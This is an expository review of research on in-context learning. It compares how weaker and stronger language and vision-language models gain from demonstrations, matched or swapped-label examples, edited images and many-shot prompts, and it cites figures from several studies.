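An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Its demonstrations are trajectories, complete records of how an agent solved another task. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested such demonstrations with GPT-4o on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. In a typical task, the agent has to log in to a payment app, find a friend's account and request $13. To build a pool of demonstrations, the team let the agent attempt 147 training tasks and kept the 141 trajectories that passed automatic checks.

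Without a demonstration, GPT-4o completed 35.1% of the 168 test tasks. One fixed trajectory, written by hand, raised this to 50.6%. A random trajectory from the agent's own pool gave 58.9%, and the one from the most similar task gave 64.0%. Two trajectories chosen to cover all the parts of the new task between them gave 65.8%. They were chosen as a set because the two most similar trajectories may both demonstrate the same part.

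The total gain was 30.7 points, and half of it came from showing any worked trajectory. Replacing the fixed, handwritten trajectory with a random one of the agent's own added 8.3 points, and choosing a similar one instead of a random one added 5.1. Adding a second trajectory and choosing the two as a set added another 1.8. Most of the benefit probably came from seeing how the apps and the code behave, which nearly any trajectory shows. A better match had a larger effect on consistency. The agent solved all three AppWorld variants of 30.4% of tasks with the fixed trajectory and 53.6% with the chosen pair.

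Each full trajectory adds about 100,000 tokens to a task, so Gupta and colleagues also tried snippets. At each step, the agent writes a short thought about what to do next. The system searches the pool for similar thoughts and adds up to two matching steps, each with the step that followed it, to the end of the prompt for that decision only. The examples therefore match the current step of the task. Snippets add few tokens and usually helped, but when GPT-4o was given the two chosen trajectories, it completed 65.8% of the tasks with or without snippets.

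Selecting demonstrations helped less when the pool matched the tasks less well. The chosen pair beat the fixed trajectory by 15.2 points on the ordinary tasks, but by 5.1 on a harder set that involved apps missing from the pool.

### Does better alignment narrow the difference between models?

Better-matched examples usually narrow the gap between weak and strong models, because weak models lose the most from badly matched ones. On the film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were 1.1 points apart with the original examples and 34.0 points apart when every example was edited. On the deduction puzzles with examples from ProntoQA, the gap between Gemma 3 4B and 27B was 47.3 points with word matching and 29.7 with embeddings.

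But with no examples, the same two Gemma models were only about 21 points apart. Choosing better examples undid most of the damage to the 4B model, but the 27B model still gained more. Better-matched examples can therefore narrow the gap between two models compared with careless examples, but still leave it wider than with no examples.

In other results, the gap between weaker and stronger models stayed about the same or widened. On the hardest logic puzzles, the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B was about 17 points with clean examples and 18 with distracting ones. In the agent tests, choosing the trajectories instead of using the fixed one raised GPT-4o's completion rate by 15.2 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 14.3 (with snippets included for GPT-4o-mini). On the edited film reviews, matching examples made Gemma 4 2B worse and left Gemma 4 31B near 100%, so the gap grew.

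The heavier losses among small models may still fit the Bayesian account, even though misleading examples hurt a strong model more than a weak one in that account's calculation. The calculation gave the strong model a prior of only 0.9. Two misleading examples cut that prior to 0.5, but they would lower a prior of 0.999 only to 0.991. Large models may resist misleading examples because their priors are close to certain. A test of accuracy alone cannot measure this, because two models that both label every sentence correctly can still differ in how sure they are.

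None of these studies varied difficulty while holding length constant, and none compared weak and strong models on examples that were wrong only in their labels. The comparisons across model sizes mostly used instruction-tuned models, and the film-review study turned off reasoning mode in its Qwen3.5 models where possible. None included the strongest systems of late 2026. A more direct test would give models of several sizes the same questions and examples of equal length, with some examples matching the questions in method and others only in subject.

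## When do stronger models gain more than weaker ones?

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, larger models usually gained more from examples than smaller ones. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues compared models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size under every prompt, and the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy often widened as the models grew. The researchers suggested that larger models might be better at picking up a task from the prompt. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows the same trend in averages over 42 benchmarks.

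The full model's gains were moderate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fitted in the prompt. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, its F1 scores in the same three settings were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. More than half of each gain came from the first example.

GPT-3 was a base model, so its zero-shot score may understate what it can do. A larger base model may have more ability for examples to bring out. After instruction tuning, the comparison should change because the instruction alone brings out much of that ability.

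Comparing BLOOMZ with BLOOM, the base model it was instruction-tuned from, allows a rough check. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) tested both, along with another base model, XGLM, on sorting short texts in 204 languages into seven topics. The models had between 560 million and 7.5 billion parameters. Few-shot prompts contained two examples per topic, fourteen in all, in the same language as the text. The team took the most probable of the seven labels as the model's answer, so no answer could be in the wrong format.

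The table gives the slope of a line fitted to F1 score (from 0 to 1) against model size. A slope near zero means larger models did no better than smaller ones. "Seen" languages are those in the model's training data.

| Model | Seen, zero-shot | Seen, with examples | Unseen, zero-shot | Unseen, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (base) | 0.0002 | 0.0561 | −0.0038 | 0.0419 |
| BLOOMZ (instruction-tuned) | 0.0254 | 0.0718 | 0.0126 | 0.0502 |
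| XGLM (base) | 0.0145 | 0.0294 | 0.0071 | −0.0050 |

Larger BLOOM models did no better than smaller ones without examples, but did clearly better with them. In BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version, zero-shot scores rose with model size, as expected. Examples still steepened the slope on seen languages by 0.046 for BLOOMZ, compared with 0.056 for BLOOM, so instruction tuning reduced the larger models' advantage in using examples but did not remove it.

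Examples lowered the smaller models' scores in four of the six combinations of model family and language group. Larger models used the examples better in every combination except XGLM on unseen languages. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain this difference, because zero-shot scores changed little with model size. The larger models were therefore hardly "stronger" in zero-shot accuracy, and their advantage appeared only when the prompt included examples.

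The advantage did not extend to translation into English. Two examples lowered the scores of XGLM and BLOOMZ at every size and helped BLOOM only slightly. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that translation may need more examples than classification.

### Labels that contradict what a model knows

If larger models are better at learning from examples, the difference should be clearest when the examples contradict what the models already know. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested this by swapping the labels in the prompt, so that positive film reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. They still scored answers against the correct labels, so on a task with two labels, a model that ignores the swap keeps its usual accuracy, and one that follows it falls below 50%.

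The experiments used sixteen examples per label and five families of models from OpenAI and Google. With correct labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% across the tasks. With every label in the examples swapped, it averaged 22.5% when scored against the original labels, so if all its replies were valid labels, it followed the new rule about 77.5% of the time. Small models barely changed their answers and often stayed above chance.

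A model's size does not perfectly predict how it responds to swapped labels. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy fell only to chance when every label in the prompt's examples was swapped. Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model for this reason, so the split between small and large is partly a matter of definition.

They also replaced the labels with meaningless ones, "foo" and "bar", so that models could learn what each label meant only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Pan and colleagues found the same contrast when they separated task learning from task recognition. Adding examples helped the larger models more. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, while the 540-billion version did much better. Each task had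 only 100 test questions, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but these differences were large.

The instruction-tuned PaLM models learned "foo" and "bar" labels better than the base versions, but they followed swapped labels less often. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthened the models' priors more than their ability to learn from examples. This may be another reason examples change recent chat models' answers so little on familiar tasks.

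*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a recent paper from Princeton, reports a close parallel in models that read images. The researchers shuffled the labels of 32 examples in simple tasks with coloured shapes. Accuracy for Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% without examples to 57.5%, while accuracy for the 2B version hardly changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. Unlike swapped labels, shuffled labels contain no rule to learn, but the results still show that the large model's answers depended on how the examples paired images with labels, and that the small model's did not.

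The reworded film reviews in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* mostly misled small models. This seems to be the opposite result, but both results fit the idea that large models are better at working out which rule the examples show. The reviews were correctly labeled, so a model that understood them would still judge ordinary sentences normally.

### Images that contradict expectation

Examples with swapped or invented labels give a model information missing from both its training and the instruction, while examples of a familiar task often give it nothing new. The Princeton study compares these two situations within the same tasks.

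The researchers used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. In ordinary images, the right answer is what a model would expect without looking closely, such as two legs for a peacock. The edited images make that answer wrong, for example by giving the peacock three legs or making the stop sign a diamond.

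Google's Gemini produced both kinds of image, so a model could not tell them apart by their origin. Two people labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept an image only when both gave that answer. They rejected 426 of the 936 edited candidates, which left 510 edited images. The set also has 650 ordinary images.

Each prompt mixed ordinary and edited examples and balanced the answers as far as possible. The researchers drew ten sets of examples for each task and averaged the results. The question and the answer format were the same for ordinary and edited images, so if examples taught only the format, they should help equally on both.

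With sixteen examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on the edited images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 on the edited images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. The table gives the gain in points on edited images for each task.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
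| Shape of sign | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Position | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

Averaged over the edited images, the 4B model gained about 4.5 points and the 8B model about 2. Each model gained about as much on ordinary images, which suggests that the examples mainly taught the models the format.

The published figures for the 32B model are inconsistent. The breakdown by task gives a gain of 15.3 points on edited colour images, but accuracy on those images rose from 70.0% to 96.7%, a gain of 26.7 points. The reported gain on edited images is 15.1 points, but the 9.7-point gain over all images implies a gain of about 24. The true gain on edited images may therefore be larger than reported.

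### Ceiling or ability to learn?

On the colour task, examples removed 89% of the 32B model's errors on edited images but increased its errors on ordinary images by 46%. Large models already do well on ordinary images, so a ceiling effect could hide gains there, but it cannot explain why errors rose on those images and fell on edited ones.

The larger model also gained more when both models started at similar accuracy. Over all the images, the 4B model scored about 67% without examples and the 32B model about 70%. With examples, the 4B model gained less than 4 points and the 32B model gained 9.7. The contrast is clearest in leg counting, because every model had plenty of room to improve. The small Gemma 4 E4B went from 30.0% to 29.8%, while Gemma 4 31B, which was also more accurate without examples, went from 42.0% to 76.4%. This did not happen in every family, since neither size of InternVL3.5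 gained as much as one point on this task.

Among five models of similar size, about 30 billion parameters each, the weaker ones again tended to gain more. Qwen3.5 27B started lowest, at 44.1%, and gained the most, 30.3 points. The two that started highest, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B, gained 9.7 and 11.5 points. The rank correlation between starting score and gain is −0.8, though five models are too few to prove much. Larger models may gain more because they can use the examples, while among models that can use them, those with the most left to correct gain the most.

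Several checks suggest that the content of the examples mattered. On leg counting, examples raised the 32B model's accuracy from 32.1% to 54.4%. When blank images replaced the example pictures, accuracy fell to 28.4%, below the score without examples, so a longer prompt alone did not help. Examples that counted plain shapes raised accuracy to 43.5%, about half of the full gain, and examples that named animals' colours raised it to only 34.6%.

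The researchers also produced part of the gain without examples. While the model wrote its answer, they blocked the parts of the image that it represented as the animal's name, such as "peacock". This raised leg-counting accuracy to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. Apparently, the model could count better than its zero-shot score showed, but its knowledge of the animal overrode what was in the picture.

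The direction task is weaker evidence. Its ordinary images show objects facing front, back, left or right, and its edited images show them facing up or down. The examples may have helped just by showing that "up" and "down" were likely answers, even though the instruction already listed them.

### When the skill is missing

Examples helped less when the model was poor at the skill itself. In the edited animal pictures, gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. The researchers then had the model count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, so that expectations about animals could not interfere. The gains still varied irregularly from one number to the next, and for 10 and 15 shapes, accuracy with examples was lower than without them.

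They conclude that examples can lead a model to use a skill it already has but do not reliably improve a weak skill. The Bayesian account also distinguishes identifying a task from being able to do it. Examples help a strong model more than a weak one if both would otherwise misjudge what the question requires and only the strong one can do the task well once it is clear.

Examples can also make small models less accurate. On simple images of coloured shapes, Qwen3.5 4B named every colour correctly without examples but only 58.2% of them with sixteen. Its accuracy at counting shapes fell from 95.0% to 23.3%, while the 27B version's went from 95.6% to 94.6%. The researchers suggest that long prompts may be the cause, since sixteen or more examples with images can exceed 100,000 tokens. The 4B model's results also varied widely between sets of examples, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points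 on the counting task.

### How many examples does each model need?

Which model gains more can depend on the number of examples in the prompt. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on Banking77, a task of sorting customer queries into 77 categories. The 70B model was consistently ahead at small and moderate numbers of examples. The 8B model caught up as the number grew, and the 70B model's accuracy dropped at the largest number.

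The researchers attribute the drop to too much conditioning on the examples, but this describes the drop more than it explains it. Prompt length may be the cause, since the longest prompts held 5,390 examples and filled the models' 128,000-token context window. The researchers call their findings preliminary because most come from this one dataset.

An earlier paper, *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024), may explain the order in which the two models improved. It proposed that weaker models need more examples to understand a task. The paper tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The weakest, LongChat 7B, averaged 51.3% with ordinary few-shot prompts, compared with 81.1% for the strongest, Llama 3 8B. On most of the benchmarks, LongChat needed more examples than the other two to reach its best score.

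Each added example also draws attention away from the question, according to Yuan and colleagues. To test this, they gave LongChat 100 examples and added blank spaces after each one. The spaces contained no information, but the model paid less attention to the question and its accuracy fell. A strong model that has grasped the task after a few examples would gain little from the rest, and they would still draw its attention away from the question.

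On this account, a test can favour the stronger model when it uses few examples and the weaker one when it uses thousands. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from three models of nearly equal size, which cannot show how the best number of examples changes with strength. Tang and colleagues' test on software requirements also counts against this account, since DeepSeek-V3 could use far more examples than the small models.

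The number of examples needed also depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues found that models needed the most examples on a test the researchers invented, which involved counting how often the letter A appeared in five options. Models had to compare several examples to work out that task, while even one example could make the format clear on the other benchmarks.

Strong models can also gain a lot from a few examples because the examples show them the answer format. In the Banking77 study's other tests, four examples raised Llama 3.3 70B from 38.8% to 93.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The study counted only exact matches, so most of this gain probably came from the format. On GPQA, where the questions are hard, four examples raised the score by only 3.9 points, and 32 examples raised it by 0.8.

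### Rules and worlds the model has not met

In some tasks, models fail to use the relevant facts even though all of them are in the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studied this with invented maps. Each map is a grid with a different fruit at every point. The model reads the list of fruits that a random walk passes through, then a few pairs such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit lies two steps to the right of the first. It must then name the fruit two steps to the right of another fruit.

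Each demonstration is a solved problem on a different map, with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits change places from map to map, so an example cannot reveal the answer to the next problem. Accuracy still rose with the number of demonstrations for all three main models, Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, and then levelled off. Accuracy improved even when the demonstrations used grids of a different shape.

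To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple program to recover the map from the model's hidden states. It did so about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the hidden states contained the map either way. They then erased the map from the hidden states, using the erasure of random information as a control. Erasing the map hurt predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that demonstrations made the model use the map more. They add that some of the gain came from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers.

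The team found similar improvements on more practical tasks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. The demonstrations were solved puzzles with other rules. Because the models rarely solved a whole puzzle, the researchers measured the share of squares they got right. Copying the input grid unchanged scores 51.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models found the rules.

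The same trend appeared in two other tasks, choosing the next action on an unfamiliar website and making legal moves in the board game Othello. In Othello, a random choice among the empty squares is legal 41.4% of the time.

In these tasks, the examples showed the model how to find and use a rule, but it had to work out the rule for each new problem from the problem itself. Examples from other subjects may have helped Gemma 3 27B with deduction puzzles in a similar way. This kind of information is missing from both the instruction and the model's usual behaviour, so it can help models of any strength. The 4B, 8B and 14B models all improved in the map experiments, which were not designed to compare weak models with strong ones. The stronger model can be expected to gain more only when the weaker one cannot use what the examples provide, as with the three-legged peacock.
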